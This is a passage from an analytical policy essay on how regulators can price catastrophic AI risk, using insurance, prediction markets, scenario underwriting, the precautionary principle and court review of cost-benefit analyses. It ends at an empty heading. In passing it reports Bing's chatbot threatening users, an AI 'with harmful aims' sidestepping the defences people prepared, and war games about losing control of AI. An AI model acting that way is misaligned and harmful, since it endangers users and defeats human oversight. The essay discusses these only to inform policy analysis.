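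Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so share prices leave out most of the harm to everyone else. If a company is worth $2 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would destroy it, its shares should be about 1% cheaper, which is less than they often move in a day. The price would be the same whether the accident killed 50 people or 50,000. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone else. Securities law requires companies to warn the people who buy their shares, who are also the people who set the price.

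### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. These markets work best for events that traders can check soon. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in early September 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 31 October at 88.5%. Anthropic published its filing only on 26 October and missed the date. One miss doesn't discredit the market, since events with an 11.5% chance do happen, but a regulator would need hundreds of such results to know how far to trust the prices, and the example accident would not provide them.

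Prices for rare events are often too high. Suppose the true chance of an accident next year is 0.1%, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 2 cents. A trader who sells the contract has to set aside 98 cents for a year and can expect a profit of 1.9 cents, a return of about 2%. If a savings account pays 4%, traders have no reason to sell, and the price can stay at 20 times the true probability. If testing removes a fifth of the risk, the example rule would pass at the market's 2% but fail by a wide margin at 0.1%. An exchange could reduce this bias by paying interest on deposits. Contracts on human extinction would be priced too low, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout.

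A regulator also wants to know e, the share of the risk that testing removes. Traders could bet on the accident in two markets, one that counts only if the government adopts the rule and one that counts only if it doesn't. Comparing the two prices can be misleading, because governments are more likely to regulate when AI looks dangerous. Suppose future systems are equally likely to be dangerous, with a yearly risk of 2%, or fairly safe, with a risk of 0.2%. The government adopts the rule in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones, and testing always halves the risk. Well-informed traders would then price the accident at 0.82% with the rule and 0.56% without it, so the rule would seem to increase the risk even though it halves it.

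### Creating a price by law

If existing markets don't price the harm, a government could create a market that prices more of it by requiring developers to buy insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for this approach over bills under which developers would choose and pay private auditors to certify their safety. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. Insurers have a reason to estimate the danger accurately, because they pay claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. Weil points out that in 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest assessments of the new danger from electricity.

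Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims, without judging which AI models are safe. Insurers would base premiums on things they can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely a developer releases a system. They would charge more where the risk is unclear, so developers could save money by making their systems easier to inspect.

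Insurance prices could give a regulator evidence about e, the share of risk that testing removes. If an insurer charges $1 billion to cover an untested system and $800 million to cover the same system after testing, it expects testing to remove about a fifth of the insured risk. Expert panels seldom produce such a figure, and the insurer would lose money if its estimate were wrong.

Weil accepts that premiums would be accurate only for the "insurable layer", his term for the harms that private capital can pay for. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than an auditor. In the example, testing costs $2 billion and halves a 1% risk of catastrophe, so the developer would choose to test only if it and its insurer together stood to lose at least $400 billion. With $100 billion of its own assets at stake, the developer would need $300 billion of cover, a thousand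 times the highest amount reported for OpenAI.

He suggests three ways to deal with losses larger than one developer can pay. First, developers could share liability for one another's disasters, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Five developers with $100 billion each could then pay $500 billion between them. Second, the government could cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism. Third, courts could award punitive damages after near misses. If near misses happen in one year in ten, damages of $90 billion each time would make the developer bear the missing $9 billion of expected loss. But if they happen in one year in 20, the damages would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the developer owns.

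One objection is that nobody has the data to price such policies. EconoFact gives the lack of reliable data as one reason insurers aren't confident that they can cover large AI losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. This is a good answer if the aim is to make developers careful, but it is weaker for cost-benefit analysis, because a premium that an insurer has raised as a precaution is not an estimate of p. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A regulator might learn more from those assessments than from the premium.

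Some developers might not find insurance they can afford. Weil says that if high premiums force a company to slow down, the policy is working. This is right if the premium is high because the AI system is dangerous. If it is high because insurers can't tell how dangerous the system is, the public may lose a useful product for no gain in safety, and that loss should count as a cost of the insurance requirement. Weil's argument that precautions against ordinary accidents also prevent catastrophes is stronger, though incomplete. Better security and containment would probably help with both, but an insurer has little reason to pay for research into a failure that would bankrupt it anyway.

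Mandatory insurance would also come too late for the first decision, because there would be no premiums until legislators passed the law and insurers wrote the policies. An official assessing the example rule needs a figure now. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks.

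## Scenario underwriting

Expert panels and insurance markets can assess only harms that someone has already described. In scenario underwriting, one group describes more of them by writing detailed stories of disasters that have not happened. Insurers or risk analysts then estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do.

### The terrorism data call

The US government already runs part of this exercise for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, many insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After a large attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible.

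Insurers have few past attacks to learn from, so the Treasury describes an imaginary one in its yearly request for information, known as the data call, and asks what it would cost them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. Insurers receive the street corner and its GPS coordinates, the size of the bomb, and the wind speed and direction. They are also told that the caesium drifts about 10 kilometres to the northeast, and which neighbourhoods mark the edge of the contaminated area. From this, they estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical bills that their policies would cover.

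The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' estimates of their losses in a 2026 scenario where terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The estimates total about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion from cyber policies. The previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, would have cost the insurers $1.5 billion.

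These totals leave out much of the loss. Small insurers don't have to answer the question, and the Treasury has asked about liability claims only once, in 2020. Insurers also count what their policies would pay rather than what victims would lose, so in the Atlanta scenario a worker's radiation poisoning counts only as a medical bill. In the example rule, deaths make up $650 billion of the $1 trillion loss, and an analyst would have to add almost all of that $650 billion to the insurers' figures.

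Under the US Treasury's *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026), each insurer reports its total loss from the attack and divides it into six parts according to who would pay, such as its customers, its own reinsurers or the government. The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is, so the answers help an analyst estimate the loss, L, but not the yearly probability, p. The Treasury comes closer to estimating probabilities for cyberattacks. It has used a risk model to simulate attacks 10,000 times on sample portfolios of policies, which gives an average yearly loss and the losses to expect once in 20 years or once in 1,000.

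### From stories to a distribution

Carpenter and colleagues propose adding the missing probabilities and applying the exercise to AI:

1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story of an AI disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the story's probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually occurred.
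4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into a figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

A story has a sequence of events, the people or machines that act in each, and the circumstances. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. They also want stories to include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In this one, a monitoring system could detect the terrorist's request to the AI model, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients.

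Such turning points could help a regulator estimate e, the share of the risk that a rule removes, because underwriters can assess the same story with and without the rule. Suppose they do this for three AI accidents that the example rule might prevent:

| Scenario | Yearly probability without testing | With testing | Loss | Yearly benefit of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids and hospitals fail | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
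| Payment systems stop | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cloud services fail | 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |

The benefits come to $1.6 billion a year and the rule costs $2 billion, so it fails. But if the writers had added a fourth accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 250 and a loss of $250 billion, and testing halved that risk too, the benefits would be $2.1 billion and the rule would pass. The result can therefore depend on how many accidents the writers include.

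Officials also receive the chances of losses of different sizes, along with the average. Without testing, the expected loss from the three accidents is $3.5 billion a year. If the accidents are independent, there is a 6.1% chance that at least one happens in a given year, a 1.2% chance of losing at least $100 billion, and a 0.2% chance of losing at least $1 trillion. An official who most wants to avoid ruinous losses can give the 0.2% figure extra weight.

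### What the model shows

Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the process with real writers and underwriters. Their results come from a mathematical model that sorts events into unimagined, imagined and observed. In the model, writing a story about an unimagined event makes it imagined, and an imagined event becomes observed if it happens. Imagined events are never forgotten in the model.

In the model, losses follow a random process that combines small, continuous changes with sudden jumps. The underwriters estimate only the jumps, which are the catastrophes. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and each costs ξ on average, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The estimator adds up these expected losses for all observed and imagined types.

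Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimator with an analyst who relies on past events and notices only a share π of the imagined risks. That analyst's estimate is lower by:

(1 − π) × the sum of λ × ξ over the imagined types

The sum for the three accidents in the table is $3.5 billion. If π is 20%, the analyst counts $0.7 billion and misses $2.8 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If the analyst gradually gets better at noticing risks, writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds.

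The comparison is less informative than it looks, because it measures the analyst's error against the estimator rather than the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures, but assume these errors average to zero. If the underwriters' probabilities were all ten times too high, the true expected loss would be $0.35 billion, and the analyst's $0.7 billion would be much closer to it than the estimator's $3.5 billion.

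Studying several types of risk in parallel makes sense because the formula adds them together. Each neglected type adds to the shortfall, while another scenario about a familiar type may teach the underwriters little. But simple addition relies on catastrophes arriving independently and at a constant average rate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real disasters can cluster or trigger one another, and say that analysts could adjust the model for this. The adjustment could be large for severe harm. For example, if three independent accidents each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of all three happening that year is 1 in a million. If the first always causes the other two, the chance is 1 in 100.

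Detailed stories also do better in the model because Carpenter and colleagues assume that detail makes loss estimates more precise without changing their average. They assume that the cost of writing a story with H events is proportional to ln(1 + H), so doubling the number of events from 5 to 10 raises the cost by only about a third. An experiment could test whether detail improves real underwriters' estimates enough to justify that cost.

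The model also assumes that the writers and underwriters are independent. The argument for this is that people can more easily be sceptical of a frightening story, and give it a low probability, if they didn't write it. In the equations, independence improves the estimate only if the underwriters lower their probabilities enough as the stories become more extreme. If they are as anxious as the writers, the process can produce a false alarm that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

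False alarms are more likely in the early rounds, because an inflated estimate is averaged with few others. Suppose underwriters put the expected loss at $0.5 billion a year in every earlier story about a type of risk, and at $10 billion in a new one. If there are nine earlier stories, the average rises to $1.45 billion. If there is only one, it rises to $5.25 billion.

### A federal exercise for AI

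In August 2026, Carpenter and two co-authors proposed that the federal government run a version of the terrorism data call for catastrophic AI risks, such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of vital infrastructure. A few months earlier, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called leading banks together to discuss the dangers of Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic.

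Carpenter argues that private companies won't do scenario underwriting well enough on their own. Lloyd's of London has studied disaster scenarios for decades, but only 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. The terrorism data call, which is mandatory for all but the smallest insurers, had more than 700 participants in 2017, by one estimate. RAND, a research organisation, has run war games in which people lose control of AI, but such games don't produce systematic estimates of the damage. The exercise could be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

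Carpenter expects underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to the least plausible disasters. The existing data call can't do that, because insurers never state how plausible the attack is. In an AI version, insurers would also need to provide probabilities, which are much harder to estimate than losses.

Underwriters have almost no record of AI disasters. Carpenter replies that an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would do the same kinds of damage that insurers already study in other scenarios. This is a good basis for estimating the size of the loss, L, but its probability, p, depends on how much AI helps an attacker or how often an AI system fails, and insurers' experience of other disasters provides little evidence about either.

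He also points out that insuring against terrorism seemed hopeless in late 2001 and is now a thriving business. The US Treasury estimates that insurers have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. But the government limits their losses, so the business can thrive even if insurers misjudge the probability of an attack.

A reader of Carpenter's essay objected that insurers have already refused to cover AI risks, adding that "One cannot insure what one cannot quantify." The exclusions described earlier confirm the refusals, but an insurer can estimate the damage from a specified accident without offering to cover it. The weakness of using a questionnaire is that underwriters don't lose money if their answers are wrong, whereas they would if they had sold a policy. Their probabilities are therefore closer to a panel's estimates than to market prices, and an agency would have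 to make the same choice about how to pool them.

### Detailed stories and their probabilities

Insurers need details to estimate losses, but every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Suppose the yearly chance of a radioactive car bomb exploding somewhere in the United States is 1 in 1,000, and that the explosion is equally likely in any of 300 cities, on any of 250 working days and in any of eight working hours. The chance that it happens in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is then 1 in 600 million. A regulator needs the probability of the whole class of attacks that the scenario represents, so someone must decide how broad that class is.

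People often mistakenly judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Separating scenario writers from underwriters doesn't remove this bias, because the underwriters still read the story.

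Lists of scenarios can also make people overlook what is missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed several major branches, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have not imagined. They also expect writers to favour dramatic or familiar events. They argue that even biased scenarios are better than none if they add new events, and they recommend using varied teams and auditing how those teams work. But for biased scenarios to be better than none, the underwriters' estimates must also be reasonably accurate.

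An agency could roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams list them separately. If each team lists 20 and 10 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of about 40, which would mean the teams missed about 10. If only two appear on both lists, the estimate is 200. Teams with similar backgrounds will think of the same things, which makes the estimate too low, and the method doesn't measure how bad the missing scenarios are.

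The total risk also depends on how the agency groups its scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues calculate the past-only analyst's error by averaging the scenarios within each type of risk and then adding up the types. Two scenarios with expected losses of $1 billion a year each therefore add $1 billion to the total if they belong to the same type and $2 billion if they don't. Carpenter and colleagues note that types must not overlap, but the agency still has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

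Splitting a scenario can raise the total even when the parts don't overlap. Suppose the writers replace the payments accident in the table with five versions, each starting at a different bank. Each should have a yearly probability of 1 in 500, but underwriters reluctant to give such small numbers might say 1 in 200. The expected loss then rises from $1 billion to $2.5 billion, the total benefit of testing rises to $2.35 billion, and the example rule passes. Underwriters could avoid this by first estimating the probability of any such accident and then dividing it among the five versions.

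One extinction scenario can outweigh the three accidents in the table combined, because even a one-in-a-million yearly probability of extinction adds more than $4 billion, as calculated earlier. Carpenter and colleagues warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that the scenario should also include humanity's likely response.

Publishing the stories is itself risky, because terrorists could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose ones they haven't imagined. They suggest keeping some stories secret, but outsiders then couldn't check part of the evidence for a rule's benefits.

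## Qualitative assessment and the precautionary principle

Officials who don't trust the probabilities they get from panels, markets or underwriters can still describe, rank or score a rule's effects without giving them money values. This is called qualitative assessment, and British officials used it when they rated reductions in AI harm as low, medium or high. Officials also need a policy for what to do when doubt remains, and the precautionary principle is the best-known one.

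### Lists, grids, scores and narratives

The simplest form of qualitative assessment is an ordered list. In Circular A-4, OMB asks agencies to list the effects they can't quantify and highlight the most important, considering how certain, large and reversible each one is. For the example rule, an official might put fewer mass-casualty accidents first and better knowledge of how AI systems fail second. Readers can then see which effect matters most, but not whether the two together are worth $2 billion a year.

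A severity and likelihood grid sorts each harm into one band for how bad it would be and another for how likely it is. Developers can use such grids under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues quote the code's example of a harm with an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact.

Officials often number the bands and multiply the two numbers. Suppose likelihood runs from 1 (below 1 in 1,000 a year) to 4 (above 1 in 10), and severity from 1 (below $1 billion) to 4 (above $100 billion), with each band ten times the one below:

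| Harm | Yearly probability | Loss | Grid score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services fail | 1 in 5 | $12 billion | 4 × 3 = 12 | $2.4 billion |
| The example accident | 1 in 200 | $1 trillion | 2 × 4 = 8 | $5 billion |
| Everyone in the United States dies | 1 in 2,000 | $4,420 trillion | 1 × 4 = 4 | $2.2 trillion |

The scores put the three harms in exactly the wrong order, for two reasons. The top severity band has no upper limit, so a trillion-dollar accident and the death of the whole population count as equally severe. Officials also multiply the band numbers, when they should add them because each band is ten times the last. Neither adding the numbers nor continuing the severity bands upwards is enough alone, but doing both changes the scores to 7, 7 and 9.

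In multi-criteria scoring, officials score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose they compare the example rule with a rule that only requires developers to report their own tests, at a cost of $400 million a year. They score cost from 10 (free) down to 0 ($4 billion):

| | Testing rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm avoided | 8 | 3 |
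| Low cost | 5 | 9 |
| Ease of enforcement | 3 | 8 |
| Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Total with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% | 5.6 | 6.3 |

Testing scores higher with the first set of weights, and reporting scores higher with the second. The choice of scale can also change the result. If officials keep the second set of weights but extend the cost scale to $40 billion, the cost scores become 9.5 and 9.9, and testing again scores higher, by 6.95 to 6.57. They can avoid this by setting the scales first and raising the weight on cost whenever they extend its scale.

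The weights also imply a dollar value for avoiding harm. With the second set of weights and the original scale, one point of cost is $400 million, so one point of harm avoided is worth 40/30 of that, or about $530 million. If that point represents saving an expected 20 lives a year, the officials have implicitly valued each life at about $27 million, twice the figure used elsewhere for the example rule.

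In a reasoned narrative, the official argues in prose how the accident could happen, what evidence supports each step, where testing would interrupt it and why the cost is acceptable. A narrative can include things that scores leave out, such as a reason to distrust a study or a link between two risks. But readers have no arithmetic to check, so a weak step is easier to miss.

### Unquantified benefits in environmental rules

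Agencies describe some benefits only in words, even when they regulate familiar dangers. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, Sinden (2019) examined the EPA's cost-benefit analyses for 45 major rules from October 2002 to September 2015. She chose the EPA because other analysts consider it the best agency at cost-benefit analysis.

| Among the 45 analyses | Number |
|---|---|
| Some benefits had no money value | 45 |
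| The EPA called missing benefits important, significant or substantial | 36 |
| Monetised benefits fell short of costs, or might have | 15 |
| Benefits fell short, or might have, and the EPA called missing ones important, significant or substantial | 8 |
| The EPA did a break-even analysis for one of those eight rules | 3 |

In nine of the 36 cases, the EPA hedged with words such as "potentially". The gaps often concerned the pollutants that a rule was meant to reduce. Of 15 rules aimed at toxic air pollutants, 13 had analyses that put no monetary value on reducing them. Ten of those analyses relied instead on other benefits, almost entirely from fine particles that the same equipment also removed. An analyst of the example rule could similarly put a value on reducing minor software failures and leave out the accident.

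Where the EPA gave reasons for not putting a monetary value on a benefit, it cited a lack of data, methods, time or money. It never argued that a benefit couldn't be valued in money in principle. More research could fill many of those gaps, but it couldn't produce accident records for AI systems that don't exist.

Sinden's count depends on how the EPA itself describes the missing benefits. An agency defending an expensive rule has a reason to call them significant, and the word doesn't show how large they are. She also didn't count missing costs. But other agencies' analyses have gaps too. Masur and Posner, whom she cites, looked at 106 major rules from all federal agencies between 2010 and 2013 and found only two with fully quantified costs and benefits.

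### How words come to count for nothing, or for anything

A cost-benefit analysis usually ends with a table showing the net benefit. For the example rule, the table would show −$2 billion, with a note about catastrophic accidents. Anyone who ranks rules by that number treats the reduction in risk as zero.

A note that the figures are incomplete is easier to overlook when officials add up the figures for many rules. Sinden describes a 2014 report to Congress in which White House officials put the yearly net benefit of federal rules from President Obama's first term at $200 billion, then explained several pages later that the figures were incomplete. She also cites Lisa Heinzerling, a former EPA official, who recalled that staff were wary of even developing rules with high costs and low monetised benefits. Cost-benefit analysis may therefore stop some rules before anyone proposes them.

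Analysts have tried to keep unpriced benefits visible. The EPA added "+B" to the totals in 13 of the 45 analyses, and John Graham, who ran White House regulatory review from 2001 to 2006, suggested rating such benefits with stars. With either method, readers can see that some benefits have no dollar value, but they still can't tell whether B is $1 million or $10 billion.

An agency can also remove a benefit from the total by reclassifying it as unquantifiable. According to Sinden, the EPA under President Trump did this with benefits of a wetlands rule that the agency had previously priced, cutting the rule's estimated benefits by 85% to 90%. The rule's costs then exceeded its monetised benefits, which strengthened the case for repeal.

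The same vagueness can help an agency that wants to regulate. An official can write that testing "substantially reduces the risk of catastrophe" whether the rule costs $2 billion or $200 billion a year, although at the higher cost it would have to lower the yearly risk of the example accident by 20 percentage points to break even. An opponent can also write that testing "substantially delays life-saving innovation". A good check is to ask the official what cost would be too high. An official who can answer has done a rough break-even analysis. If no cost would be too high, the description does not affect the decision.

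### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle guides decisions under doubt and qualitative assessment describes effects, so officials can use either without the other. The British officials described harms in words but still preferred light regulation, while maximin applies an extreme form of caution to a table of money losses.

The best-known weak form of the principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, whoever wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe. An AI developer could not release a system until it had proved that the system would not cause a disaster.

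The choice of form matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. On the expert panel's estimates described earlier, the example rule could pass or fail. The government can't adopt the rule if it must prove that the rule is worthwhile, and developers can't avoid it if they must prove that testing is unnecessary. Under the weak form, officials still have to judge whether testing is cost-effective.

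Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They consider precaution a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which they say obliges states to prevent threats as well as refrain from killing. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, don't directly address the risk of extinction.

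Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. Their conclusion goes further than the weak form, which rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't create a duty to regulate. They rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero, but so is the risk of many imaginable disasters. Even if governments had a duty to act, that duty wouldn't determine whether they should require testing, fund research or ban some systems.

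Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, because precautions can do harm too. A regulator who holds back a medicine until its maker proves it safe may let patients die. Delaying an AI system that saves lives would also cause deaths, so its developer could demand that the regulator prove the delay safe.

Supporters of precaution reply that most of the harm from a delay stops when the delay ends, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. This reply is strong when the danger is extinction but much weaker for the example accident, because people who die waiting for a treatment don't recover either. In that case, officials would have to compare the expected deaths from the accident with those from the delay instead of appealing to irreversibility.

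Sunstein's alternative, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, applies when officials can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes. They should take special care to prevent those outcomes, but should still consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. The European Commission took a similar position in 2000. It said that officials should examine the advantages and drawbacks of both acting and not acting, but should not reduce this to an economic calculation. Both versions avoid the objection that precaution forbids everything, but they require much of the judgement that a simple principle was supposed to replace.

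### How much evidence to require

People who reject the strong form of precaution still disagree about how much evidence lawmakers need before regulating. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting the standard too high can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They think limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some uses, but is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register large AI models.

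They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. A record of success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful launches. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court.

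Casper and colleagues propose 15 aims for regulation, including risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully met nine of them in February 2025, and the United States had fully met one, by setting up a government AI institute.

Opponents argue that lawmakers should not regulate to prevent harms that nobody has shown to be likely. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because no past data exist to check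 them against. If they are right, lawmakers who act on such estimates impose a definite cost for a benefit that could be zero.

Casper and colleagues compare these demands with the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. The comparison shows that companies can use doubt to delay regulation, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real. By the mid-1960s, researchers had studied the deaths of many thousands of smokers, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

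Their strongest point is that a company that mistakenly has to register a model only fills in some extra forms, so lawmakers don't need much evidence to require registration. The example rule is harder to defend this way because, although it is a process rule, it costs $2 billion a year. It also becomes substantive if regulators can block the release of a system that fails. The more a rule would cost if the danger turned out to be small, the more evidence lawmakers should need, whether the rule is called process or substantive.

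The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 article, also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto. The report counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. Newsom then signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before releasing a system.

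### White House review

Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews them, and to show that the benefits justify the costs. Those benefits and costs include effects that are hard to quantify but "nevertheless essential to consider", so an agency can submit a rule with unpriced benefits. Sinden notes, however, that the same order and OMB's guidance also tell agencies to choose the option with the largest net benefit, which nobody can identify when large benefits are unpriced.

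OIRA seldom stops a rule outright. Susan Dudley, who ran it from 2007 to 2009, reported in 2022 that agencies had withdrawn about 6% of the rules they submitted, and that OIRA had formally returned fewer than 1%. More often, OIRA's staff negotiate changes. They may ask for a break-even analysis or a cheaper version of the rule.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2025 order on "gold standard science" also requires agencies to base their decisions on reproducible and transparent science. An AI agency could meet this standard with a safety test that other laboratories can repeat, but would have more trouble doing so with an expert's estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

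### What courts accept

Nobody can sue an agency simply for breaking these executive orders. Challengers instead rely on the statute behind the rule and on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court explained that an agency must consider the relevant evidence and rationally explain its choice. The government lost that case because it had repealed a safety requirement without good reasons, so the standard also applies to deregulation.

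*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) shows how demanding a court can be. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. As Justia's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011) explains, the SEC has a statutory duty to consider a rule's effect on efficiency, competition and investment. According to Ballotpedia's *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, the court found that the SEC had framed costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically", had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it couldn't, and had not answered serious objections.

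In *Michigan v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) ruled 5–4 against an EPA decision to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The statute allowed regulation if it was "appropriate and necessary". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) explains that the EPA therefore had to consider cost when it first decided whether to regulate. The dissenters thought it was enough that the EPA had considered costs later, when it set the emission limits.

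The EPA estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year and benefits of $4 million to $6 million, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. But the EPA had put a money value on only one harm from mercury, the loss of IQ in children whose mothers ate fish caught for recreation in inland waters. Sinden reports that this choice cut the population counted by a factor of 15, and that one study put the cardiovascular benefits at 17 times the IQ benefits. Even if both corrections applied in full, $6 million would become only about $1.6 billion. The EPA's estimated benefits exceeded the costs only when it included those from reducing fine particles, which raised the total to at least $37 billion. The majority left open whether the EPA could count those additional benefits, and said that the agency didn't have to put a money value on every effect.

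Courts have also upheld rules whose benefits agencies had not quantified. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to require some investment funds to register and report data, partly to help prevent financial crises. The judges wrote that the law doesn't require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". In 2014, the same court accepted the SEC's decision not to quantify the humanitarian benefits of a rule on minerals from war zones, although it struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds.

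The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been less lenient. In 1991, it overturned the EPA's ban on most asbestos products. It said unquantified benefits can "tip the balance in close cases" but can't cause a "wholesale shift" in it. The statute in that case required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, so the ruling doesn't bind agencies acting under other laws. In 2023, the same court ruled against an SEC rule on share buybacks. The SEC had said it couldn't quantify some effects, but it hadn't addressed commenters' suggestions for doing so.

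*Loper Bright* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still review an agency's factual and policy judgements under the more lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. A court can therefore strike down a rule without examining its cost-benefit analysis, if it decides that the statute doesn't allow the rule.

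### How an AI rule would fare

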